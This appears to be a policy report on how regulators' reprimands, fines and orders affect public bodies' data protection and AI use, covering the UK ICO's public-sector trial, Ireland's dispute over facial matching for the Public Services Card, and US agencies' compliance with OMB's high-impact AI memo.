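The most concrete evidence of change follows a reprimand to the DWP for failing to black out key information in a document. In July 2023 the ICO asked the chief operating officers' network how its members planned to avoid the same mistake, and in January 2024 it asked what they had done. Of the ten that answered, seven had changed their internal data-protection processes, four had tested existing ones, and four had updated staff training or raised awareness. Two gave no update.

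In this case, a sanction against one department apparently prompted others to act, which a circular fine might also have done if it had attracted enough attention. The ICO's follow-up probably also contributed, because departments have a reason to act if they expect a regulator to ask in six months what they have done. The ICO relied on the departments' own accounts and did not measure whether they made fewer redaction mistakes afterwards.

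The reprimanded bodies often said that discovering the breach had prompted the changes. One official recalled that by the time the reprimand arrived, it contained very little that the organisation had not already addressed. The Ministry of Defence said the ICO was not its only reason to act, but had made it act faster. In a separate case, the ministry said that a reprimand over a backlog of requests from people wanting to see their data had helped it get the resources to fix the problem. A reprimand could plausibly work this way when managers already know about a problem but have not paid to solve it.

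### Local bodies lost an argument for spending

Data protection officers outside central government were more negative. Several, including some in local authorities, said the weaker threat of fines made it harder to ask for resources or keep colleagues interested in compliance. An officer in policing said senior colleagues now took the consequences less seriously. A health trust said the policy had done "more harm than good". One officer had avoided publicising the policy because staff who believed they could be fined were more careful.

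Public bodies also brought up the policy early in conversations with the ICO about their breaches, to point out that they would not be fined. The misunderstanding that the ICO had stopped fining them altogether lasted until 18 months into the trial, when it fined the Ministry of Defence £350,000 and showed what "egregious" meant. The ministry had exposed the email addresses of people eligible for its relocation scheme for Afghans who had worked with Britain.

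These complaints suggest that the threat of a fine can be useful even if an actual fine is not. A data protection officer who wants money to test software has to compete with everyone else who wants money. "We could be fined a million pounds" is a good argument, whether or not the fine would just move public money around, because managers don't want to have to find a million pounds. Losing the threat would probably do the most harm in bodies where data protection already had little support.

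Reprimands also seem to have relied on the threat of a fine. One central-government officer said the risk was easier to explain to colleagues when they knew how large the fine would have been. Another found it helpful that the ICO had fined some public bodies, because it meant a fine was still possible. These officers' support for reprimands is therefore poor evidence that reprimands would work as well if the law ruled out fines, as in France.

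The ICO reduced the threat of fines for both central and local government, but it increased its contact with senior managers only in central government, and many local bodies were barely aware of the published reprimands. A council with an ICO official at its management meetings might have responded just as well as a department did. The difference in their responses therefore may not mean that central government responds to embarrassment and local government to money, although that explanation fits local bodies' finances, since a fine from a national regulator costs a city real money.

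Some people in central government were unhappy too. One departmental officer described getting action on data protection as "an uphill battle" and said the department's lawyers had advised that the risk of ICO enforcement was low. Of the 22 officers surveyed, four thought the policy had reduced their influence, three thought it had made them more influential and 12 saw no change.

### How good is the evidence?

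The ICO reviewed its own policy. The economists who did the review had not designed or run the trial, and they published many unflattering findings. But they were asking public bodies to tell their regulator whether its policy was making them behave better. Those bodies had some incentive to speak well of the policy, and data protection officers had an incentive to say that their jobs needed more support.

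The trial also had no control group, because the ICO reduced fines for all public bodies at once. The ICO had little data from before the trial, and many of the cases it decided during the trial were about conduct from before June 2022, which the new policy could not have influenced.

The two rounds of the officers' survey are hard to compare, and the ICO was not sure whether opinion had really changed. The share who agreed with the policy fell from 93% in November 2022 to 68% in July 2024, but the ICO warned that the samples differed. In 2022, 28 people answered, with several from some departments, and in 2024, 22 answered. When the ICO asked the officers in 2024 how their own views had changed, eight had become more supportive and five less so.

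The number of data breaches that public bodies reported to the ICO depends less on opinion. The figures below are for the 12 months to June of each year.

| Sector | 2022 (before the trial) | 2023 | 2024 | Change from 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 220 | 169 | 200 | −9% |
| Local government | 895 | 957 | 1,128 | +26% |
| Health | 1,761 | 1,855 | 2,216 | +26% |
| Education and childcare | 1,367 | 1,426 | 1,718 | +26% |
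| Justice | 136 | 171 | 213 | +57% |

These figures give the officers' accounts only weak support. Reports fell in central government, which had the ICO's attention, and rose in the other sectors shown, but one body could account for much of the fall, and perhaps for all that remained of it by the second year. The Crown Prosecution Service, which the ICO counts as central government, reported 37 breaches in 2021, 21 in 2022, one in 2023 and none in the first half of 2024.

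The rise elsewhere is hard to interpret too. A hospital may report more breaches because it has become careless, criminals have attacked it, or its staff have become better at noticing and reporting mistakes. The ICO had not expected the trial's effects to show up in these figures within two years. Figures for companies, which still faced full fines, could have shown whether breach reports were rising everywhere, but the ICO did not include them in the comparison.

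The trial therefore did not establish whether public bodies broke the law more or less often once large fines became unlikely. But it produced believable accounts of how sanctions work inside an organisation. These are consistent with the American studies of police budgets and water pollution, in which payment was at most one of several reasons to change. There is even less evidence on automated systems. The ICO found little sign that the policy had affected public bodies' use of new technology, although one officer warned that police forces experimenting with sensitive data needed to face consequences for ignoring expert advice.

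### A permanent policy, with bias on the list

Some lawyers thought the trial was too lax, while others wanted the ICO to treat companies the same way. The law firm Slaughter and May objected that a reprimand can damage a body's reputation and that the body cannot appeal it. The ICO replied that bodies can comment before it issues a reprimand and, although they have no statutory right of appeal, can ask a court to review the decision.

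The ICO made the approach permanent in its *Public sector approach* (November 2025), which still reserves fines for egregious cases but explains better what those are. The ICO will consider actual or potential harm to people, whether the body acted deliberately or very negligently, and whether it had broken the law before. Its examples of harm include discrimination or bias from automated decision-making, and distress or loss of dignity from illegal monitoring.

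A British department that used nationality in a risk model, as the Dutch benefits office did, could therefore be fined, but the ICO decides case by case and may still reduce the amount. Someone would also have to discover the bias and prove it. The policy should at least restore some of data protection officers' argument for spending money on testing automated systems, provided managers believe the ICO would impose a fine.

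Between August and November 2026, the ICO announced five cases against public bodies, in which it issued five reprimands and no fines. Three of these cases involved poor data security or the mishandling of personal information. *ICO Reprimands Criminal Records Office After 2023 Breach* (Muncaster, 2026) reported failures to patch and monitor computer systems. *Data Cymru reprimanded over failings that exposed children's data* (Eichler, 2026) described a ransomware attack that exposed the data of 3,300 people. *ICO Reprimands Staffordshire Police After Domestic Abuse Breach* (Muncaster, 2026) covered a serious breach of personal information.

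The remaining two cases involved software that can affect how officials treat people. London's Metropolitan Police had used Auror, a platform on which shops and police share information about shoplifting, without formally approving it. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that officers and staff opened about 500 accounts between March 2023 and September 2024 and uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. One part of the platform uses image matching to suggest links between incidents and individuals. The force had not done the risk assessment that the law requires before such processing.

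The ICO issued the Metropolitan Police an enforcement notice as well as a reprimand because it found that the force still had no adequate way to ensure that staff used only approved technology. The combination makes sense because the reprimand addressed past conduct and the notice addressed the continuing failure. Edwards had promised such combinations in 2022 but seldom delivered them during the trial.

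The Home Office got only a reprimand for Helios, a border watch-list system launched in October 2024. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), a dedicated team had corrected errors in the previous system in real time. Under Helios, users had to report errors to the original data's owner, but the Home Office had not set up a proper way to do so. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the record to correct. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. Uncorrected errors could lead officials to detain travellers for extra checks or refuse them entry.

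The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, a year after the launch. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The reprimand cannot have caused these substantial repairs, because it came later, on 25 November 2026. The ICO's investigation might have prompted them, and the ICO took them into account when it chose a reprimand.

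Helios went live seven months after the ICO's notice about GPS tags. In both cases, the Home Office had started using a system before properly addressing the risks to the people it covered, so the notice evidently did not change how the whole department prepared new systems. Under the 2025 policy, an earlier infringement on a similar subject makes a new one more likely to count as egregious, but the ICO still judged a reprimand proportionate. It told the Home Office that the permanent solution must let staff correct errors without delay, but set no binding deadline for putting that solution in place.

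## When a regulator fines a ministry or orders it to stop, what happens to the system?

Unlike the Home Office with Helios, Ireland's Department of Social Protection got a binding deadline. It applied to software that compares faces when people register for a Public Services Card. In June 2025 the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), gave the department nine months to identify a valid legal basis for this use of biometric data or stop it. The DPC also reprimanded the department and fined it €550,000. The system was still running when the DPC imposed these measures.

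A year later the order and the fine were both on hold, and the government was preparing to let people use the card in more places.

### Templates of 70% of the population

People must register through a process called SAFE 2 to get the card or to receive welfare payments from the department. Software turns each applicant's photograph into a template, a set of numbers describing the face, which it can compare with other templates. In 2021 the department held templates for 70% of the population, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces conclusion of investigation into use of facial matching technology* (2025). The Social Democrats, an opposition party, put that at 3.4 million people in *Government must pause Public Services Card until data protection concerns are addressed* (2026).

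The department long denied using biometric data. It argued that an "arithmetic template" made from a photograph did not count, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department facing 24 legal actions over use of biometric data*. The label matters because the GDPR gives biometric data extra protection.

The DPC rejected this argument. It reasoned that a state collecting face data on such a scale needs a law precise enough for people to foresee what officials may do with the data. It found that the department had not identified such a law. Because the department had no legal basis for collecting the templates, it also had none for keeping them. The DPC also found that the department had told applicants too little and had left required details out of its assessment of privacy risks.

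But the DPC did not object to SAFE 2 in principle, and it found no evidence of inadequate security. The department could therefore have obeyed the order and kept the software by citing an adequate law or by getting parliament to pass one, an option few companies under a stop order have.

### The first dispute lasted two years

The DPC and the department had already had one dispute over the card. In August 2019 the DPC reported that the state could not require people to get a card for services other than welfare, such as a passport or driving licence. It also objected to the department keeping all the documents applicants submitted.

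The minister refused to withdraw the card or change its use as the DPC wanted, telling the Oireachtas (2019), the Irish parliament, in September that doing so would be inappropriate. The minister cited strong legal advice, convenience and high public satisfaction. The DPC served an enforcement notice that December. The department appealed to the Circuit Court and told the Oireachtas (2020) that it could not comment further while the case was before the courts.

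The two sides settled in December 2021. Under the terms, set out in the Data Protection Commission's *DPC welcomes resolution of proceedings relating to the Public Services Card* (2021), the department acknowledged that other public bodies could not make anyone get a card unless legislation specifically allowed it. Those bodies had to offer at least one other way to prove identity. The department also accepted that it should not keep every applicant's documents indefinitely, and it was already giving applicants much more information.

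The DPC won these real concessions without a fine, but the notice alone had not been enough, since the department resisted it for two years. The Law Society of Ireland's *Data watchdog and DSP settle Public Services Card dispute* (2021) reported that the appeal had been due in court that same week. The imminent hearing probably pushed both sides to settle, because either could have lost.

The settlement did not cover the face templates, which the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had left to a separate inquiry. The DPC opened that inquiry in July 2021 and took almost four years to finish it. The department kept collecting templates throughout. By the time of the decision, it had changed the supplier of its facial-matching software, according to a footnote in the DPC's *Inquiry concerning the Department of Social Protection*.

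### An order on hold

The department appealed on 7 July 2025, four weeks after the decision. In Irish Legal News' *Department of Social Protection to fight GDPR ruling in court*, a spokesperson said the department believed its use of biometric data was lawful and had consulted the Attorney General's office, the government's legal adviser.

The order's deadline was 9 March 2026. Irish Legal News' *Privacy campaigners warn of ‘legal quagmire’ with PSC ID plan* reported that the department had neither identified a lawful basis by then nor stopped. In April the department told The Journal that it was continuing because it had obtained a stay on the whole decision, including the order to stop, until the High Court ruled on the appeal (*Government to make Public Services Card a form of identification*). It did not say when the stay was granted. If the court granted it before 9 March, the department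 did not disobey the order, because an order has no force while a stay lasts.

The fine was also on hold, because under Irish law an appeal automatically suspends a data-protection fine. It was small, at about 16 cents for each of the 3.4 million people. It was also less than 1% of the €69 million that the card had cost by 2020, a figure the digital-policy scholar Elizabeth Farries (2026) cited in evidence to a parliamentary committee. If Ireland caps fines on public bodies at €1 million, as the ICO's comparison of European laws indicates, the DPC could not have set the fine much higher. A fine that a national ministry pays to its own state is also close to circular.

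That left the reprimand as the only part of the DPC's decision that could still have any effect during the appeal, because people who had read it would still know what it said even if a court suspended its legal force.

### When will a court grant a stay?

Suspending a fine during an appeal is fairly harmless, because the department can pay later. Deciding whether to suspend an order to stop is harder. If the court leaves the order in force and the department wins, the department will have shut down a lawful system unnecessarily. If the court suspends it and the department loses, officials will have spent months or years unlawfully processing people's faces, which nobody can undo. In Ireland, a body that appeals an order must therefore ask the court for a stay.

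The Irish Supreme Court set out a new test for such requests in 2026, in a case about a company. On 30 April 2025 the DPC had fined TikTok €530 million and ordered it to suspend transfers of European users' data, which staff in China could read remotely. The High Court granted TikTok a stay on the orders, and the DPC appealed.

Under the usual Irish test, from the 2012 case *Okunade*, an applicant had only to show an arguable case before the court weighed the harm on each side. *Okunade* dealt with decisions that affect one person or a few, such as deportation orders. The DPC wanted the court to use an EU test instead, which requires serious doubts about whether the decision is valid and an urgent need to prevent serious and irreversible damage.

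The Supreme Court kept to national law but made its test stricter for regulators' decisions that protect large numbers of people. Matheson's *Raising the bar*, a law firm's account of the judgment, lists seven parts, which in plainer words are these:

1. The applicant must have at least a case that it can properly put to a court.
2. Except in the most unusual circumstances, it must also have a strong case, meaning one that is likely to succeed at trial.
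3. If damages could make up for most of the applicant's losses, the court should rarely grant a stay.
4. If damages are not available, the court should not ask whether anyone could calculate the losses.
5. The court then compares the irreparable harm to the applicant, if it gets no stay and wins, with the harm to the public, if the applicant gets a stay.
6. Where the law exists to protect the public or the users of a service, the court should rarely grant a stay that would endanger this protection.
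7. The cost of obeying is not enough by itself. The applicant needs something more, such as a cost clearly and substantially out of proportion to the public interest at stake.

Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* quotes Mr Justice Murray calling this expense "a cost of conducting business in certain sectors of the economy". A law firm's note, ByrneWallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial* (2026), adds that he regarded such stays as "wholly exceptional".

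TikTok kept its stay anyway. The High Court had already heard the full appeal, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether TikTok's case was strong. Murray said that if the case was strong, a stay would have been justified, because the risks to users were not significant and an immediate order would have had an immense effect on TikTok. TikTok had estimated that it could lose more than €1 billion. Even under a test that sounds very strict, a large organisation can have good prospects of a stay if stopping would be disruptive enough.

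The Supreme Court ruled some time after March 2026, so the department probably got its stay under the older, easier test. It is unclear whether it would have met the new one.

| | TikTok | Department of Social Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the DPC's decision | 30 April 2025 | 9 June 2025 |
| Fine | €530 million | €550,000 |
| Time before the order took effect | Six months | Nine months |
| How people can avoid the processing | Stop using the app | Give up welfare payments and other services |
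| State of the appeal | Heard in March 2026, since decided | Still in court in July 2026 |

The fourth row counts against the department. Benefit claimants who object to how the department uses their facial images cannot go elsewhere for their benefits, so the sixth part of the test, on protecting the public, should weigh more heavily than it did for TikTok's users. The department would also have had to show that its case was strong. Its confidence is weak evidence of that, because it also cited strong legal advice in 2019 and then conceded the main point in the settlement.

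The department could reply that the DPC had found no security failure and did not object to the policy. It could also argue, as no company can, that it acts for the public. If it had to stop matching faces, it might miss some fraud or register claimants more slowly, and both would harm the public interest that the court is supposed to protect. Murray's remark about the cost of doing business does not fit a welfare ministry very well. It is uncertain how much weight an Irish court would give these arguments, because the Supreme Court was dealing with a commercial platform.

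A court can also limit the damage that a stay does. As conditions of its stay, TikTok had to do what it could to get its appeal heard by March 2026 and tell its users about the DPC's decision in plain language, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The appeal was heard that month. The department mentioned no such conditions when it described its own stay. A campaigner quoted in *Irish National ID Cards carry 'very, very big risks'* (Wilson, 2026) said on 9 July 2026, a year after the department filed its appeal, that the department was still in court.

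### A losing appeal can be worth it

A department that gets a stay can gain from an appeal it expects to lose. Suppose that each month of using a system is worth v to the department, the appeal takes m months and the legal costs are c. Leaving the fine aside, the appeal pays whenever

m × v > c

In a hypothetical case, a department keeps using a system worth €50,000 a month during a 24-month appeal, and so gains €1.2 million. After €300,000 in legal fees, it is €900,000 better off even if it loses the appeal.

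A faster hearing (a smaller m) reduces the department's gain from delay, and refusing the stay removes it. Raising the fine does not help, because a department that appeals and loses owes the same fine as one that never appealed, and a larger fine gives it more to win if the appeal succeeds.

In July 2025 the data-protection consultant Daragh O'Brien predicted that the Irish case would probably reach the EU's Court of Justice, take several years and cost hundreds of thousands of euros in legal fees. He called the appeal a waste of taxpayers' money in the Irish Examiner's *Government's appeal of fine over Public Services Card*. If he is right about the fees, the appeal could cost about as much as the €550,000 fine. It may well be a waste if the aim is only to avoid the fine, but it makes more sense as a way to keep the system running.

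The department may have appealed because it sincerely thinks the law is on its side, not just to gain time. If the High Court agrees, the stay will have spared it a pointless shutdown. But a department that was merely unwilling to stop would have the same incentive to appeal.

An appeal also limits what the department and the regulator say in public. In 2025, as in 2020, the department declined to discuss the matter because it was before the courts, and this time the DPC did the same. When a member of parliament asked in May 2026 whether the biometric system now had a proper legal basis, the DPC's witness said that was for the court to decide. If a reprimand works through embarrassment, an appeal weakens it somewhat, because the regulator can no longer repeat its criticism in public.

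Members of the public had made little progress through the courts either. In early 2026, the department told parliament's Public Accounts Committee that it knew of 24 outstanding Circuit Court cases about the card or the retention of biometric data, all dating from before the DPC's 2021 inquiry. A spokesperson told the Irish Examiner that the cases had "not progressed".

### A bill for the card but not for the templates

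The order briefly pushed the department towards making its biometric processing compliant, but the department then appealed. According to an unofficial transcript of that May hearing, VideoParliament's *William Aird* (2026), the DPC's witness said there had been preliminary conversations about possible legislation to achieve compliance.

If the department's account is right, a new law should have been a simple remedy. Its spokesperson told the Irish Examiner that the DPC was not concerned that the biometric process had "caused harm", only that the existing provision was not clear and precise enough, which a government can fix by redrafting it. The government may have chosen not to because a new law might look like an admission that the old provision was inadequate, at a time when the department was defending years of collection and two dozen lawsuits.

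In 2026 the government brought forward the Social Welfare and Other Matters Bill, which would let holders use the card as proof of identity with anyone, including banks and utility companies. Holders could also choose to add their date of birth to prove their age. Until then, a body outside the permitted list committed an offence if it accepted the card as identification.

The department's case for the change is reasonable but limited. A passport or driving licence costs money and the card is free, so people who have neither document gain most. The department says nobody could demand to see the card.

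Farries objected that the bill deals almost entirely with how people use the card and not with the face-matching behind it. Farries argued that parliament should ask, before widening the card's use, whether the unlawful processing had stopped and, if a valid legal basis now existed, where it could be found. Farries also doubted that the card would stay voluntary, because people will feel they have to get one if landlords and banks come to prefer it and treat other documents as slow or suspicious. Farries's minimum demands included removing the holder's personal public service number from the card and either ending the biometric processing or stating its legal basis explicitly.

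The DPC was milder. Its witness agreed that the card risked becoming compulsory in practice and called for a comprehensive review of the legislation behind it, but had found nothing of significant concern in the plans for consent. The Social Democrats wanted the government to drop or postpone the changes. By late September, the opposition was making the claim in the headline of The Irish Times' *Changes to Public Services Card will create ‘de facto’ national ID card* (2026). Heather (2026), in *Changes to Ireland’s public services cards ignite debate over national ID*, also reported a dispute over whether the system was truly optional.

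The bill does not legalise what the DPC prohibited, but it may make the order harder to enforce. Everyone who gets a card to use at the bank has to go through SAFE 2 first. If the department loses in court after another million people have come to rely on the card, it will have a better argument for more time to comply.

Levinson's theory that officials respond to votes is a plausible explanation for why the sanctions did not deter the government. Ministers had been citing strong public support for the card since 2019, and the Irish Examiner reports that millions of people use it daily. Campaigners and opposition members were angry, but a regulator's finding about the precision of a statute is unlikely to lose a minister many votes. The British officers who said that senior managers hate public criticism were mostly talking about mistakes that nobody would defend, such as failing to black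 out a document, whereas the Irish department was defending a policy.

### It is easier to accept a fine for something already abandoned

The Dutch Finance Ministry did not contest its 2021 fine, although it was five times as large as the Irish one. The benefits office had already retired its risk model, so the ministry had only its money and reputation left to protect, and an appeal would have prolonged the embarrassment.

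Britain's Home Office was in a similar position, since its GPS ankle tag pilot had ended three months before it received the enforcement notice. The Irish department, by contrast, was still using its software every day.

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the countries differ in other ways. Still, they suggest that a ministry may accept a sanction without protest because it no longer has to give anything up. Cases in which the body still wanted the system are a better test of whether a regulator's orders work, and on that test the Irish experience is discouraging.

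The order of events also helps to separate the effect of the fines from that of other pressures. The Dutch fine came too late to affect the model, and the Irish department made its 2021 concessions without a fine, while it faced an enforcement notice and an approaching court date. Neither government made any documented change to its system because of a fine. The Irish order of 2025 did lead to discussion of changing the law. The fine alone would have given the department no reason for that discussion, because it could have paid the €550,000 and continued matching faces.

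## Do agencies obey an internal rule to fix high-impact AI or switch it off?

Ireland's welfare department could ask a court to suspend the regulator's order. A US federal agency has less room to fight the main rule on its own use of AI, because the rule comes from the White House, which the agency answers to. The rule was issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management and is directed by Russell Vought. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around their riskiest AI or stop using it.

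This memo, usually called M-25-21, sets no penalties and creates no rights for the public. How agencies respond to it therefore shows whether an order from higher up in government is enough to make them fix high-impact AI or switch it off.

### What the memo requires

An AI system counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including face matching by law enforcement, medical diagnosis, hiring, benefits decisions and the detection of fraud against government services. Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, so an agency could use a fixed formula to cancel benefits without applying any of the safeguards. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are also exempt.

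For high-impact AI, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before using it.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights.
3. Keep monitoring it for errors and harm.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Keep it under human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
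7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

If a high-impact use of AI does not meet the required practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. A small, short pilot is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety or unacceptably impede critical operations.

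Most of the checking happens inside the agency. The chief AI officer oversees compliance but must also promote AI. The person who reviews an impact assessment must not have helped develop the system, but works for the same agency. Vought encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a system's results accept its risks. OMB can ask for the records and gets a report on each waiver, but nobody outside the agency has to examine the system.

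Agencies already knew most of these requirements. A March 2024 memo from the Biden administration, M-24-10, had labelled some AI systems "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". According to Just Security, from December 2024 agencies had to report these systems, apply minimum practices and stop using any system they could not make compliant. Vought's memo replaced M-24-10 but kept many of its practices, so by April 2026 agencies had had two years to prepare.

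### The deadline passes

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. Around the risk management deadline, reporters compared the latest inventories with earlier ones and asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had documented the most compliance work. It had filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses, some of which help review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams. It had also retired four other uses or moved them back to development, which freed them from the requirements.

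The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. Its previous inventory had no risk labels, so an outsider cannot tell which uses those were. The new inventory lists a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the monitoring as still in development and the independent review as not yet completed. The State Department's inventory had no information on an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. A department spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, but the inventory listed a third high-impact use, previously a pilot, as retired.

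The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) avoided some of the work by reclassifying AI uses as not high-impact. Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The EPA reclassified a system for managing records, while its one deployed high-impact use still did not meet the requirements. These changes may well have been right. An office assistant isn't obviously a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and Energy may have been too cautious the first time.

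At least five departments neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security. Justice and Homeland Security have the most high-impact uses after Veterans Affairs, so the public had no update on much of what the rule was meant to control. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days, but the department had a year's notice.

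Hardly any agency used a waiver. The one FedScoop described was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review, although the review wasn't required because the department had classed the tool as not high-impact.

Waivers are probably rare because it is easier to relabel a use as not high-impact. To waive a practice, the chief AI officer has to assess the risks of that particular system, report to OMB within 30 days and certify the waiver again every year. An agency can avoid all seven practices at once by rebutting the presumption that a use is high-impact, which only requires an official to send the chief AI officer a written explanation and the agency to publish a summary.

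### Is a label a loophole?

In OMB's combined inventory for 2025, 12% of about 3,600 uses were high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The comparable share in 2024 was about 16%. The drop does not necessarily mean that agencies relabelled many high-impact uses, because part of it comes from NASA, which added some 400 entries after it began to report research projects. Only one of NASA's entries was high-impact, and without NASA the 2025 share would be nearly 14%.

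The number of high-impact uses rose to about 430. FedScoop's growth figure implies there were about 340 in 2024, while the lower total for that year in Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) implies about 280.

Better evidence of relabelling comes from the 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. In January 2026, Homeland Security had 46 active uses of this kind and 51 classed as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

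Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* found that none of the four riskier uses in the department's 2024 inventory had kept that status. One was a tool for handling reports about the safety of children who had left the care of the department's refugee office. In 2024, its tasks included recommending which reports staff should deal with first. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that the forms are complete. The inventory doesn't show whether the department stopped using the tool to rank reports or only stopped mentioning it. Ending the ranking would remove the riskiest function, which a rule like this should encourage, but changing only the description would do nothing for the children.

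Agencies often justify such decisions by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Froude (2026), an analyst at the group Democracy Forward, objects in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that people cannot review an AI's output without being influenced by it. Froude's example is surveillance towers that alert border agents when software detects what is probably a person. Homeland Security argues that the AI "merely alerts" agents, but agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

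The memo supports Froude on this point. Vought wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. He added that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would leave less room for excuses, but it would also cover search tools and other aids that contribute little to the decision, even in sensitive processes, and agencies might spend a lot of effort assessing harmless software.

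In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, made a stricter version of the agencies' argument. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that the office's director advised that AI which helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. The director reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work has a separate justification for the decision.

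The test is sensible if officials do all of that. A border agent would fail it, because nobody can review the stretches of desert that the tower did not flag. An official with a ranked list of 2,000 applicants would probably fail it too, but the agency itself judges whether the official passes.

Staff cuts make independent review harder. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, as saying the government no longer had the resources for it. Rojas seems to have meant IT and security work, not decisions about benefits. Still, an agency that removes the human reviewer can no longer cite that reviewer as a reason the AI is not high-impact.

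### Homeland Security reports three months late

Homeland Security had filled in most of the safeguard sections for its high-impact uses when it posted its updated AI inventory in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Some of these systems, including the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify, had been in use in January with safeguards unfinished. The memo required the department to stop using any that were still not compliant on 3 April, but the update does not show whether it did.

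Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the department, retired two high-impact tools. One was the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated how likely migrants outside detention were to abscond, on a scale of one to five. The other scored job applicants' résumés and had been in use only since January.

The department retired the Hurricane Score after ICE had used it for seven years, but FedScoop reported no official reason. The retirement might be the rule's biggest success, or the tool may not have helped ICE as intended, as Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, guessed. The résumé tool was retired while ICE was under scrutiny over how it vetted recruits, and that scrutiny could explain its retirement just as well as the rule could.

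ICE moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to the pilot stage, although it had been operational since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection, another part of the department, downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published.

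The department did upgrade one tool, a screening aid for airport security, to high-impact. It also disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed. Outsiders might never have found this out if the department had not been required to publish it.

### What an outsider can tell from an inventory

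An outsider has to infer what happened by comparing two versions of an inventory. Someone who saw only the July version would not know that the department had erased anything. Even someone who saw both would find at least two possible explanations for most changes.

| Change between two inventories | If the rule worked | If it did not | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty safeguard fields are now full | The agency tested and assessed the system | Staff only filled in the form | Test results and the assessment itself |
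| "Deployed" becomes "retired" | The agency gave up a system it could not fix | The tool had failed anyway, or a similar one replaced it | A reason, and the name of any replacement |
| "Deployed" becomes "pilot" | The agency cut back to a small trial | Staff use the tool as before | Number of users and an end date |
| "High-impact" becomes "not high-impact" | The agency removed the risky function | The agency changed only the label | A description of what changed in the tool |

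In the last row, the new label could also correct an honest mistake, as it may have done with Copilot.

The inventories are weak evidence in other ways. Agencies write their own entries, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that some offices are unsure what to report. Some agencies do not give each use a permanent identifier, so a renamed tool can look like a new one. The Justice Department said its inventory was incomplete because of restrictions on sharing information, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

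### When the agency judges itself

The rule had some effect without a sanction. Veterans Affairs published a record of safeguards for 90 systems, and several agencies retired AI uses or said they had stopped some. The deadline's effect on the safeguards themselves is less certain. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its risk management in more detail in 2024 than in its first inventory for 2025, so the deadline may have prompted the department to publish work it had already done.

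The department was also unusually willing to class its systems as high-impact, doing so for 59% of its inventory, compared with less than 1% at Health and Human Services. Veterans Affairs treats patients in its own hospitals, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A duty to test high-impact AI does not protect people affected by a system that the agency has classed as something else.

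A fine for missing safeguards could lead more agencies to declare that their systems are not high-impact. Suppose an agency can either spend $200,000 on testing and assessing a system or write two sentences on why it is not high-impact, which is about as much as Health and Human Services published. The fine gives the agency more reason to write the two sentences, unless somebody outside the agency can overrule them.

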